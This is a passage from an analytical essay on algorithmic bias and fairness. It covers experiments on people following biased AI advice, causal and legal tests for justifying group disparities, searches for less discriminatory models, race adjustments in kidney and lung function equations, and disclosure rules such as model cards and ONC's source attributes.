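The widely quoted finding that people follow biased AI up to 90% of the time comes from the severe conditions. The moderate conditions are in a way more worrying, because people's choices matched the AI's almost exactly. People resisted only when the bias was total. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor were strongly influenced by them. When the AI recommended no white candidates, this group was about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than it had been without AI.

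However, the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the advice didn't mean choosing a weaker one. It may be sensible to use a recommendation to break a tie. Real candidates usually differ more, and a recruiter might overrule the software to keep an obviously better one. The "moderate" bias is also far stronger than anything Gao and colleagues found in recent chat models, where the largest racial effect was about 3 points.

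Wilson and colleagues tried one possible remedy by having some participants first take an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people associate race with status. In most comparisons, taking the test seemed to shift choices by about 13% towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual differences was significant.

### Professionals who were told about the bias

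The participants in that experiment had no reason to suspect the software, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave professionals a clear warning. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The EU's AI Act relies partly on human oversight to prevent discrimination, and people in these jobs might have to provide it.

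Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" model that didn't use sex or nationality, and others had a "generic" model that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The generic model's users learned in advance that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Its LIME explanations also showed the points it added or subtracted for sex and nationality.

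People were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led them to favour men and discriminate against Italians.

Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. People can thus ignore most of a biased model's recommendations and still discriminate in the direction it suggests.

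The participants had been told about the bias, so a failure to notice it can't explain this result. Financial incentives might. Recruiters earned more if they picked an applicant who was good at arithmetic, and lenders earned more if they picked one who paid back more. The generic model had learned from real applicants' results, so some participants may have decided that its use of sex was profitable. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally saw it as their job to represent their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines in the name of fairness.

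*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the centre's summary, recommends clear rules on when to overrule the software and continuous checks on the decisions people make with it. It also suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

### Does it help to flag a risk without recommending an action?

The form of the advice may matter more than the explanation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis line. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, whose race and religion the researchers varied at random. Participants chose between sending medical help and, if they thought he might become violent, calling the police.

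Some participants had no AI, while the rest had advice from either an unbiased model or one that was more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either prescriptive ("you should call for police help") or descriptive, only flagging a risk of violence. The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, comparing African-American men with white men, and Muslim men with men whose religion wasn't mentioned. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If people called the police for 40% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 51% of African-American men.

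| Participants and advice | African-American men | Muslim men |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, no AI | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Clinicians, biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Clinicians, biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| Others, no AI | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Others, biased recommendation | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Others, biased flag | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. Clinical training gave little protection against these recommendations, but flags seemed to let both groups keep their original judgement.

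The evidence that flags remove the bias is weaker than this suggests. Each version had only about 80 to 115 participants of each kind. For clinicians who saw biased flags, the plausible range for African-American men is 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 found with recommendations. The evidence that people paid less attention to flags is much clearer. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would do so, while a biased flag had no detectable effect.

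But flags also made people less responsive to good advice. An unbiased recommendation raised clinicians' odds of calling the police by a factor of 2.74, while an unbiased flag raised them by a factor of only 1.57. Flags from either model had no significant effect on the other participants. A hospital that switches from recommendations to flags may therefore gain protection against a biased model but lose some of the benefit of an accurate one. That could be a good trade if the hospital has little evidence about how the model treats different groups.

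A recommendation may also change how much evidence people want before they decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared two designs in an experiment with 290 people. One recommended an answer, and the other helped people examine possible answers. The groups performed equally well, but those who received recommendations were satisfied with less evidence and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. An organisation that checked only its staff's overall accuracy would miss this change.

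### Can a warning about bias make decisions fairer?

One recent experiment is more encouraging. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 members of the public to grant or deny parole using profiles adapted from the COMPAS data. Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, which racial group it disadvantaged, and which inputs caused the bias.

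Daish and colleagues found that people were significantly fairer with the charts than on their own by most of the study's measures. For example, the average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates fell from 26.6 to 11.1 percentage points. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

However, the experiment can't show whether people catch a biased model, because it didn't include one. The researchers balanced the recommendations to favour neither race and generated the charts from random numbers. People also agreed with the AI about as often with the charts (57%) as without them (59%).

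The improvement itself may not be real. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. The researchers ignored the direction of each person's gap, so opposite gaps don't cancel out, and the average gap tends to be larger by chance when people make fewer decisions. The last row of this table shows the average gap to expect from people who are right 60% of the time regardless of race.

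| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy gap between races | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort their results. But people who had no racial bias and were unaffected by the charts would have produced much the same pattern. A better test would use a model that was actually biased, warn people about it accurately, and have them make the same number of decisions each way. Goyal and colleagues came closer to this, and found that a warning with an explanation was no better than neither.

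Showing people the training data doesn't seem to work either. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) gave 769 people a prototype that recognised emotions in faces. In some versions, the happy faces in the training data were white and the unhappy ones were Black. Most participants didn't notice any bias, although Black participants were more likely to notice it when the unhappy faces were Black. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most people began to notice the bias only when the system made mistakes with Black faces and did well with white ones. Someone who handles one patient or applicant at a time rarely sees such a comparison unless their organisation collects the results and shares them.

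## When can a learned difference between groups be justified?

Someone who has found a disparity still has to decide whether to remove it. A lender that approves fewer people from one group may have discriminated, or it may have predicted correctly who would repay.

Finding the cause of a disparity explains it, but justifying it requires a reason why acting on the difference is acceptable. The health-cost algorithm ranked Black patients too low because it used cost as the label, but that doesn't justify giving sicker patients less help.

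Some technical work treats explaining a difference between groups as the same thing as justifying it. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) counts the effect of group membership on a decision as justifiable if it passes through at least one "explaining" variable. This works only if someone has already decided which variables are good enough reasons for a difference.

### Four common defences

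Organisations often argue that the groups differ in risk. This justification holds only if the outcome records aren't themselves skewed and the disparity is no larger than the difference in risk. Even an accurate statistic may not be enough. Los Angeles made its female employees pay about 15% more than men into their pensions because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court accepted the statistic in 1978 but ruled against the city, because the law protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly on insurance premiums in *Test-Achats* (2011).

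A lender might instead defend a particular input as relevant. One check is whether the input still predicts repayment among people of the same group. If a postcode predicts repayment only because it reveals who belongs to group B, it will not predict repayment within group B. But a relevant input can have too much influence. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods. Location may help predict a loan's risk, but it becomes a means of discrimination if its influence is not limited.

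Another defence is that the model is more accurate for everyone, sometimes because it uses a protected attribute openly. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) found that about 2% of Asian patients had diabetes when a race-blind model put their risk at 1%. Adding race to the model corrected this error, but adding family history and other factors instead did not. This defence is strong in screening because the doctor and the patient both want a correct estimate. It is weaker in lending, where an applicant gains nothing from an accurate refusal.

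Finally, an organisation may argue that people would make worse decisions, as defenders of Amsterdam's Smart Check did. Good evidence for this would justify preferring the model to people, but not to a fairer model. Scale also matters, because an applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can try another firm, but if all the firms use the same software, it may reject them everywhere.

### Tracing the paths from group to decision

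The causal approach tries to make these arguments precise. It asks how group membership comes to affect a decision, then permits some of the routes and forbids others. For a loan, the routes might be:

- group → decision
- group → income → decision
- group → district → decision

Each arrow means "affects". In the direct route, a lender treats people differently because of their group, which almost everyone would forbid. Many people would permit the route through income, because income affects whether someone can repay. People disagree about the route through district.

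In *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017), Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser define discrimination as an effect through the forbidden paths. The analyst measures the direct path by estimating how the score would change if a person's group changed while their income and district stayed the same. The analyst measures the path through income by keeping everything else fixed and substituting the income the person would have had in the other group. Nobody can observe that income, so the estimate depends on assumptions, such as that nothing unrecorded affects both income and the lender's decision. Without enough assumptions, the data may not determine the effect.

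Suppose group B's average score is 12 points lower than group A's, with 2 points coming directly, 6 through income and 4 through district.

| Permitted paths | Points that remain unjustified |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Income | 6 |
| Income and district | 2 |

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) uses this kind of split to separate what a business need can excuse from what it can't.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes weak from strong business necessity by how each treats cut-offs. Under weak business necessity, group may affect the score along a permitted path only as much as it affects the real outcome, and the cut-off may not add to the difference. Strong business necessity also allows whatever difference the cut-off adds. For the earlier lender with two districts, permitting the path through district in the weak sense would not justify a cut-off that approved everyone in one district and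 nobody in the other.

### Who chooses the permitted paths?

One objection is that labelling causal paths as fair or unfair is itself the moral question. In admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, women had a lower overall acceptance rate than men because they more often applied to competitive departments. Within departments, the gap disappeared. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) describes an analysis that labels the path from gender through department to admission as fair. But that label would be much harder to defend if schools had steered girls away from certain subjects, or if the university had given fewer places to subjects that women preferred.

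Income raises the same problem if employers pay members of group B less for the same work. A lender that relies on income then passes the discrimination on, and all 12 points may be unjustified. The arithmetic doesn't show whether they are. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) acknowledges that the designer has to choose the paths, with social consensus and the law expected to guide the choice.

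In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) propose that lenders publish their diagram before using a model, so that they can't change their justification later. They tested the idea on 10,000 simulated applicants, measuring the share whose decision would change if their sex changed along forbidden paths only. In one version, the model approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women, but the whole gap ran through permitted variables, so the measure was zero. In another version, with a direct penalty for women, the measure was 43%, but it fell to 1.2% when the researchers left the direct arrow out of the diagram.

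A lender could therefore pass its own audit by choosing a diagram that favors it. Honest experts may also disagree. When Kareem and Çeliktaş had two experts label the arrows independently, the experts' agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The causal approach is still useful because it shows exactly what people disagree about. If someone objects to the lender's use of districts, everyone can see how many points depend on whether that use is justified.

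### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

Philosophers have also argued about whether a disparity in errors needs a justification at all. Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), defends the view that it need not be unfair. He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin with a known bias, and a forecaster who predicts heads whenever heads is more likely. Here is a version with round numbers:

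| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 10 land heads 90% of the time, 10 land heads 10% | 10 land heads 60% of the time, 10 land heads 40% |
| Expected share of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

The forecaster uses all the available information and treats every coin alike, so people in room B seem to have no grounds for complaint. Yet the error rates differ greatly between the rooms, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates.

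I think the example proves that much, but real groups differ from the rooms because a person's risk score is an estimate from data, while the coins' biases are facts. If a group suffers more errors because the bank has worse data on it, its members could reasonably complain.

Deborah Hellman gives error rates more weight in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that predictive value concerns what a decision-maker should believe, whereas fairness concerns how they should act. She therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which can reveal how the decision-maker balanced the harms of the two mistakes. In the earlier credit-limit example, the bank wrongly denied the offer to 240 reliable customers in group A and wrongly made it to 40 unreliable ones, a ratio of six to one. In group B the ratio was one to one. To Hellman, such a difference suggests unfairness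 without proving it. The bank could reply that it used the same cut-off for everyone, but it would then have to defend its scores.

Hellman has also argued that people have a duty not to compound injustice. If group B has lower incomes because of past discrimination, a lender that refuses its members because of their incomes makes the original wrong worse, even if its predictions are correct. Other reasons can outweigh this duty, such as the harm of lending to people who can't repay. The duty helps explain why people often still object to using a difference between groups after they accept that it is real.

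### What the law asks

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which concerns neutral practices with unequal results. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, set out the steps of a disparate impact case. The plaintiff shows a disparity, such as different approval rates for men and women. The defendant can then argue business necessity, meaning that the practice serves a legitimate goal. The plaintiff can still win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the goal equally well. (Federal agencies have cut back their enforcement of this doctrine since 2025.)

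According to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), creditworthiness is the only business aim that courts have accepted as justifying disparities in lending outcomes. A lender presumably couldn't defend a disparity by showing that its model predicts who will put up with a high interest rate.

The paper also audits a financial technology company, using a test from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender sets a higher bar for one group, its loans to that group should be more profitable. Loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, as were loans to men compared with loans to women. By Becker's test, the company was more lenient with Black borrowers and stricter with women. But this evidence is only suggestive, because average profit, like predictive value, also depends on borrowers far from the cut-off.

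EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is unlawful, however accurate the prediction, unless a specific exception applies. Indirect discrimination is lawful if the organisation can show an objective justification, meaning that it pursued a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a claimant has established a presumption of discrimination, the organisation has to prove necessity, which includes showing that a less harmful method would not have achieved the aim. In an American case, the plaintiff has to identify the less harmful alternative.

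### Two models with similar accuracy

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 600 would repay, and in group B, 500 would. The lender uses one model and has found another.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 600 | 550 |
| Approved in group B | 400 | 450 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Approved applicants who default | 110 | 113 |
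| Reliable applicants refused | 210 | 213 |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 83.7% |

A perfect model would approve 60% of group A and 50% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.83. The real difference in repayment could therefore justify a ratio of about 0.83, but not 0.67. The rest of the disparity arises because the current model approves 540 of the 600 reliable applicants in group A (90%) but only 350 of the 500 in group B (70%). The alternative approves 495 of the reliable applicants in group A (82.5%) and 392 in group B (78.4%).

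The switch costs the lender almost nothing, but 45 reliable people in group A lose a loan, while 42 reliable people in group B gain one.

Whether the alternative counts as legally less discriminatory depends on the definition. Laufer and colleagues require it to be at least as accurate overall, and it narrowly fails that requirement. Liu and colleagues, who offer a statistical test for whether an alternative exists, require it to be at least as accurate for each group. It clearly fails this one, because its mistakes about group A rise from 120 to 160. In practice, some lenders accept slightly lower performance. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1–2% of the best.

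The US housing department's guidance on costs has been inconsistent. In 2020 it said that firms need not accept an alternative with "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it said that some added cost would not rule out an alternative.

### How often do alternatives exist, and how hard are they to find?

Models with the same accuracy often make their mistakes about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Laufer and colleagues proved that a trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates is unavoidable only for models that are already very good. They measure a model's usefulness by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, if both kinds of mistake matter equally. Here a positive is someone who would repay. An equally useful rule with no disparity exists whenever the model's usefulness is at most

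1 − min(n₁/n₊, n₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and b₁ and b₂ are the groups' repayment rates, with b₁ the higher. For the hypothetical lender, this is 1 − 0.91 × 0.1, or 0.91. Its current model scores only 0.81 − 0.12 = 0.69.

So the lender can't claim that the disparity was mathematically unavoidable. But the proof allows rules that pick out individuals as if their outcomes were already known, which no real model can do. Finding the least discriminatory rule is also NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Laufer and colleagues show that a lender with full information could efficiently get very close to that rule, but real lenders have only samples.

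They then retrained the same kind of model 100 times with small random changes, chose the one with the smallest disparity, and tested it on new data. On a census dataset, the chosen decision tree's gap in selection rates was 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average tree's, with no clear loss of usefulness. For a random forest, which combines many trees, the reduction was only 1 point, but usefulness rose slightly. For logistic regression, the reduction was 1.7 points, and usefulness fell. On a much smaller dataset of German borrowers, where the disparity was already tiny, nothing improved significantly.

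This evidence only partly supports *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), which argues that equally good models with less disparate impact almost always exist. The paper concludes that a company can hardly call its model necessary unless it has reasonably searched for alternatives. A duty to search seems justified even if many searches find little, since retraining is usually inexpensive and the company has the data.

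A company also needs to know when to stop searching for a less discriminatory model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the company state the cost of training another model and the value it places on reducing the disparity, then stop once the expected reduction is no longer worth the cost. The method puts an upper limit on that expected reduction, which the company could show to a court. On public credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent, and sometimes fewer than ten models were enough.

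The lenders who build thousands of models still have reason to do so, because they vary the design, whereas retraining the same design explores only a narrow range of models. A company that has exhausted that range can still try different inputs or a different label, as the health-cost researchers did.

Courts should also be careful with hindsight. In Laufer and colleagues' experiments on the census data, the model that looked fairest during the search was also the fairest on new data 30% to 73% of the time. An honest company will therefore sometimes reject a model that would have turned out better. A plaintiff can also build a model that memorises the existing applicants and beats the company's model on every measure, but would be useless on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to judge whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work in future.

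### Race in kidney tests

Medicine has gone further than most fields in removing race from its formulas and measuring the effects. To estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, doctors usually use creatinine, a waste product from muscle, along with age and sex. For decades the standard American equations also raised the result for Black patients. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace this adjustment to what they call the misconception that Black people have more muscle on average.

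The 2009 equation multiplied Black patients' estimated kidney function by 1.159. Patients not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. For two patients of the same age and sex with the same blood test result, the equation could give 18 for the white patient and 20.9 for the Black patient, who would have to get sicker before starting to build up waiting time.

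The best argument for keeping race in estimates of kidney function is calibration. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* points out that a given estimate corresponded to about the same measured kidney function in Black and non-Black patients under the 2009 equation, but not under the race-free 2021 equation. According to *CYSTATIN C*, the 2021 equation tends to slightly underestimate function in Black patients and slightly overestimate it in others.

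*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* found that race-specific creatinine equations tended to overestimate Black patients' kidney function, although results varied greatly between studies. Overestimates delay specialist care, and Black Americans already have much higher rates of kidney failure.

Part of this dispute is a conflict between calibration and error rates. One study found that the 2009 equation overestimated kidney function in Black patients whose measured function was poor. *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates* replies that any imperfect estimate tends to be too high for people with very low true values, so the test should be whether patients with the same estimate have the measured function it predicts. That is statistically fair, but a very sick patient whose estimate is too high still waits longer for treatment.

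### Who gained and who lost from the kidney change?

The American transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function in July 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to restore the waiting time Black candidates had lost. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the effect on 181,314 candidates. In total, 21,119 people regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time (HealthDay, 2026). Transplants for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with no significant change for other candidates. By the end of the study period, 7,484 of those who regained time had received a kidney (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

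Moving some people forward in a queue moves others back, so I would be more cautious than the outside doctor who concluded that the policy "did not harm individuals of other races". Black candidates made up 31% of the total, so if every extra kidney they received would otherwise have gone to someone else, the other candidates would have lost about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings. The study's estimate for them was a gain of 0.6, but the overall transplant rate was rising, which probably hid or offset any loss.

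At the Chicago hospital that Obayemi and colleagues studied, only 109 of 274 eligible patients got time back. Another 104 could not because the hospital couldn't find the old blood tests they needed as proof. Patients whose earlier care was scattered or who were diagnosed late are likely to have the fewest records.

Lower estimates can keep Black patients from getting other treatments. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients in early drug trials. Removing the race term raised the number who would be ineligible or need an adjusted dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. Deleting the term from the 2009 equation, as the simulation did, lowers estimates more than switching to the refitted 2021 equation does. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found that switching to the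 2021 equation made little difference for diabetes drugs.

### Race in lung tests

A lung test measures how much air someone can blow out, and doctors compare the result with the prediction for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The GLI-2012 equations for making this prediction also used race and predicted less air for Black people. Their 2022 replacement, GLI-Global, averages across racial groups.

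Suppose the old equations predict 3.0 litres for a Black patient and 3.5 for an otherwise identical white patient, and the new equation predicts 3.31 for both. If each blows out 2.5 litres, the Black patient's result falls from 83% of the prediction to 76%, and the white patient's rises from 71% to 76%. Doctors usually treat 80% or more as normal, so the Black patient's result would now be classed as abnormal.

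Projections for the whole United States show how much depends on the choice of equation.

| Effect of switching to GLI-Global | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of non-obstructive impairment, such as small lung volume | Up 141% | Down 69% |
| Adults whose results would bar them from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Yearly disability payments to veterans | Up $1.1 billion | Down $0.5 billion |

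The same change can therefore bring a Black patient earlier treatment and a larger disability payment, but also disqualify them from a job. The medical effects are also mixed, because surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a Black patient's lung cancer. This spares some patients a dangerous operation but denies others a possible cure.

*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) connects this to the conflict between fairness measures. Scores from race-specific equations have about the same distribution in every group, so a hiring cut-off excludes a similar share of each group. With race-neutral equations, the same score means about the same risk of death whatever the patient's race, which is what a doctor needs. In 1978, American regulators required a race adjustment in cotton mills to stop employers from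 rejecting Black applicants. A justification for using race in one decision may not apply to another decision that uses the same test.

Removing race didn't remove the need for a judgement about causes either. If pollution and poverty have damaged Black people's lungs, doctors shouldn't treat the damage as normal. If the difference is harmless, they shouldn't treat it as disease. Adibi and Sadatsafavi measured how far the new equation moves from the old prediction for Black people towards the one for white people:

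(new prediction − old Black prediction) / (old white prediction − old Black prediction)

In the example this is 0.31/0.5, or 62%, matching the figure from national survey data. In effect, GLI-Global treats 62% of the gap as the result of harmful conditions. That number came from giving four racial groups equal weight, not from a medical judgment. A separate study by Adibi and others put the share at about 26%.

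Predicting deaths more accurately doesn't show that an equation is better at recognising healthy lungs. Supporters of removal often point out that the new equation predicts symptoms and deaths about as well as the old one, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested an absurd equation that predicts the same lung function for everybody, regardless of age or height. Its AUC for deaths within ten years was 0.79, compared with 0.64 for GLI-Global and 0.60 for GLI-2012, probably because old people have less lung capacity and are more likely to die.

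### Replacing race with what it stood for

A better solution may be to measure the factors that race was a proxy for. Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, looked for such factors in nearly 160,000 healthy adults from Britain and the United States. Smoke, air pollution and other current exposures explained almost none of the racial differences in lung function, although a single measurement may miss the effects of childhood exposure to pollution. Sitting height, which reflects trunk length, explained up to 26% of the difference between Black and white people. For Black people, an equation with sitting height and waist size had an average error 13% lower than GLI-Global's in the British data and 24% lower in the American data.

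People can be less comfortable with a substitute for race than with race itself. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe a survey of 994 people in 43 countries in which 75% were comfortable with the use of race or ethnicity in medical calculators, but only 47% with the use of postcodes.

Shah and colleagues also found that, in the American data, adding race to an equation with only age, sex and height cut the error for Black people by 29.5%. Once the equation included sitting height and waist size, adding race cut the error by just 0.9%. In the British data, however, adding race still cut the error by 40% when the equation included those measurements, so something that matters to those patients' results remains unmeasured.

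## What should users and affected people be told about a known bias?

An organisation can have good reasons to keep using a model it knows works less well for one group. It then has to decide whom to tell and what to say, and both depend on what each audience can do about the bias.

| Audience | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital, bank or agency buying the system | Refuse it, test it on local data, change the cut-off or negotiate the contract | Training data, label, and results by group with their uncertainty |
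| The person using its advice | Handle certain cases differently | Which cases, which kind of mistake, and what to do instead |
| The person the decision concerns | Correct wrong data, ask for a review or complain | That a model was involved, what data it used, and how to challenge the result |

A buyer can do a lot with a table of error rates, but a nurse in the middle of a shift or someone who has just been refused a loan can't.

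### Model cards and datasheets

The usual document for buyers is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It states a model's purpose, training data, tested performance and known limits, and the uses that the developer advises against. It should report performance separately for each group and for combinations of groups. One example in the paper was a smile detector for photographs. When it reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other people, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

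A datasheet does a similar job for a dataset. Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea from electronics, where components come with specification sheets. The dataset's creators explain why they collected it, whom it includes, who is missing and where the labels came from. For the health-cost algorithm, the most useful fact to include would have been that the label was the cost of care. A hospital could then have asked whether cost was a good measure of need, without seeing any patient records.

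For both documents, the developer normally chooses which patients to test the system on and which groups to report. Good results at the developer's hospitals may not carry over to the buyer's. If a document doesn't mention a gap between groups, there may have been none, or nobody may have checked.

### How much do approved medical devices disclose?

Public documents about medical AI rarely contain results by group. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues examined the public summaries of 130 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2015 and 2020. Only 17 mentioned that the evaluation had considered performance in different demographic groups.

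A larger review by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), covered 692 devices approved up to 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% didn't give their ages. Reporting who was tested is much less demanding than reporting how well the device worked for each group.

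European documents are not obviously better. In 2024 Jana Fehr and colleagues scored how well the public documentation of 14 approved radiology products covered topics such as training data and limitations. The median score was 29%, and the best was 61%.

These studies cover only public information, and they suggest that a buyer usually has to ask the company about testing. A company may have given the regulator more information, or may share more with a hospital under contract, so the number of untested devices can't be worked out from these figures.

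### The American rule on source attributes

For about two years, a federal rule has required American developers to provide much of this information without being asked. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record software, which hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. Its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, listed 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to comply, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

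According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performed and how the developer will monitor it. Several concern bias directly, such as the developer's approach to reducing it and any fairness measures from testing. In its guide *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, AHIMA, an association of health-records professionals, expected organisations to use the attributes to judge whether a tool was "fair, appropriate, valid, effective, and safe".

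Authorised users can also revise the attributes, so a hospital that found a gap among its own patients could record it there for the next user to see. But the rule did not require anyone to run a fairness test. For some entries, including fairness on data from outside the developer's own tests, the software could indicate that no information was available.

ONC published its HTI-5 rule on 28 October 2026. From 28 December, developers of certified software will no longer have to provide source attributes. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends federal certification checks on how developers manage their tools' risks, including drift. The proposed rule would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removed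 only 14, but kept the proposed change to source attributes.

### Did anyone read the attributes?

ONC gave its reasons in the proposal, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 29 December. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes during care. ONC also said it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute, or that anyone had withdrawn a bad algorithm or tested an algorithm locally because of the rule.

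ONC had also predicted that better-informed hospitals would choose better sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now believed that these benefits were not appearing. Developers of certified software also complained that other technology companies selling similar tools didn't have to follow the rule. ONC accepted this and said it lacked the legal power to treat them all alike. Finally, the new administration had revoked the executive orders on AI and racial equity that ONC cited when it adopted the rule, and had told agencies to remove barriers to AI development.

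The lack of evidence is a weaker objection than it seems, because hospitals had had the attributes for less than a year when ONC wrote the proposal, and the rule didn't require anyone to publish how often users opened them. That was also too little time to disprove a forecast of savings over ten years. The complaint about other companies is fair, but it supports extending the rule to them at least as much as it supports the proposal.

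ONC is probably right about clinicians, though. A doctor whose patient is deteriorating is unlikely to stop and read 31 entries, and there seems to be no data showing otherwise.

According to Nonalgorithmic, most of the public comments opposed removing the attributes, and some argued that the people who actually read the attributes are the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026) warned more generally that the proposed changes to certification could shift liability to doctors.

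Some evidence suggests that hospitals used the attributes when buying tools. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, from a governance guide for academic medical centres, requires the documentation when a hospital adopts a new clinical AI tool. It also reports that the rule led several major centres to adopt model cards as a standard format, but it doesn't report how many tools hospitals rejected or changed as a result. The evidence is limited on both sides, but it supports dropping the bedside display more than dropping the documentation.

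*Nonalgorithmic* reports that ONC also argued in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. But many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use inputs such as race, sex or age, which is hard to do without information from the developer. ONC's own leaflet for clinicians, *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), had presented the source attributes as a way to help comply with that rule and urged readers to tell developers, "show me the source attributes!"

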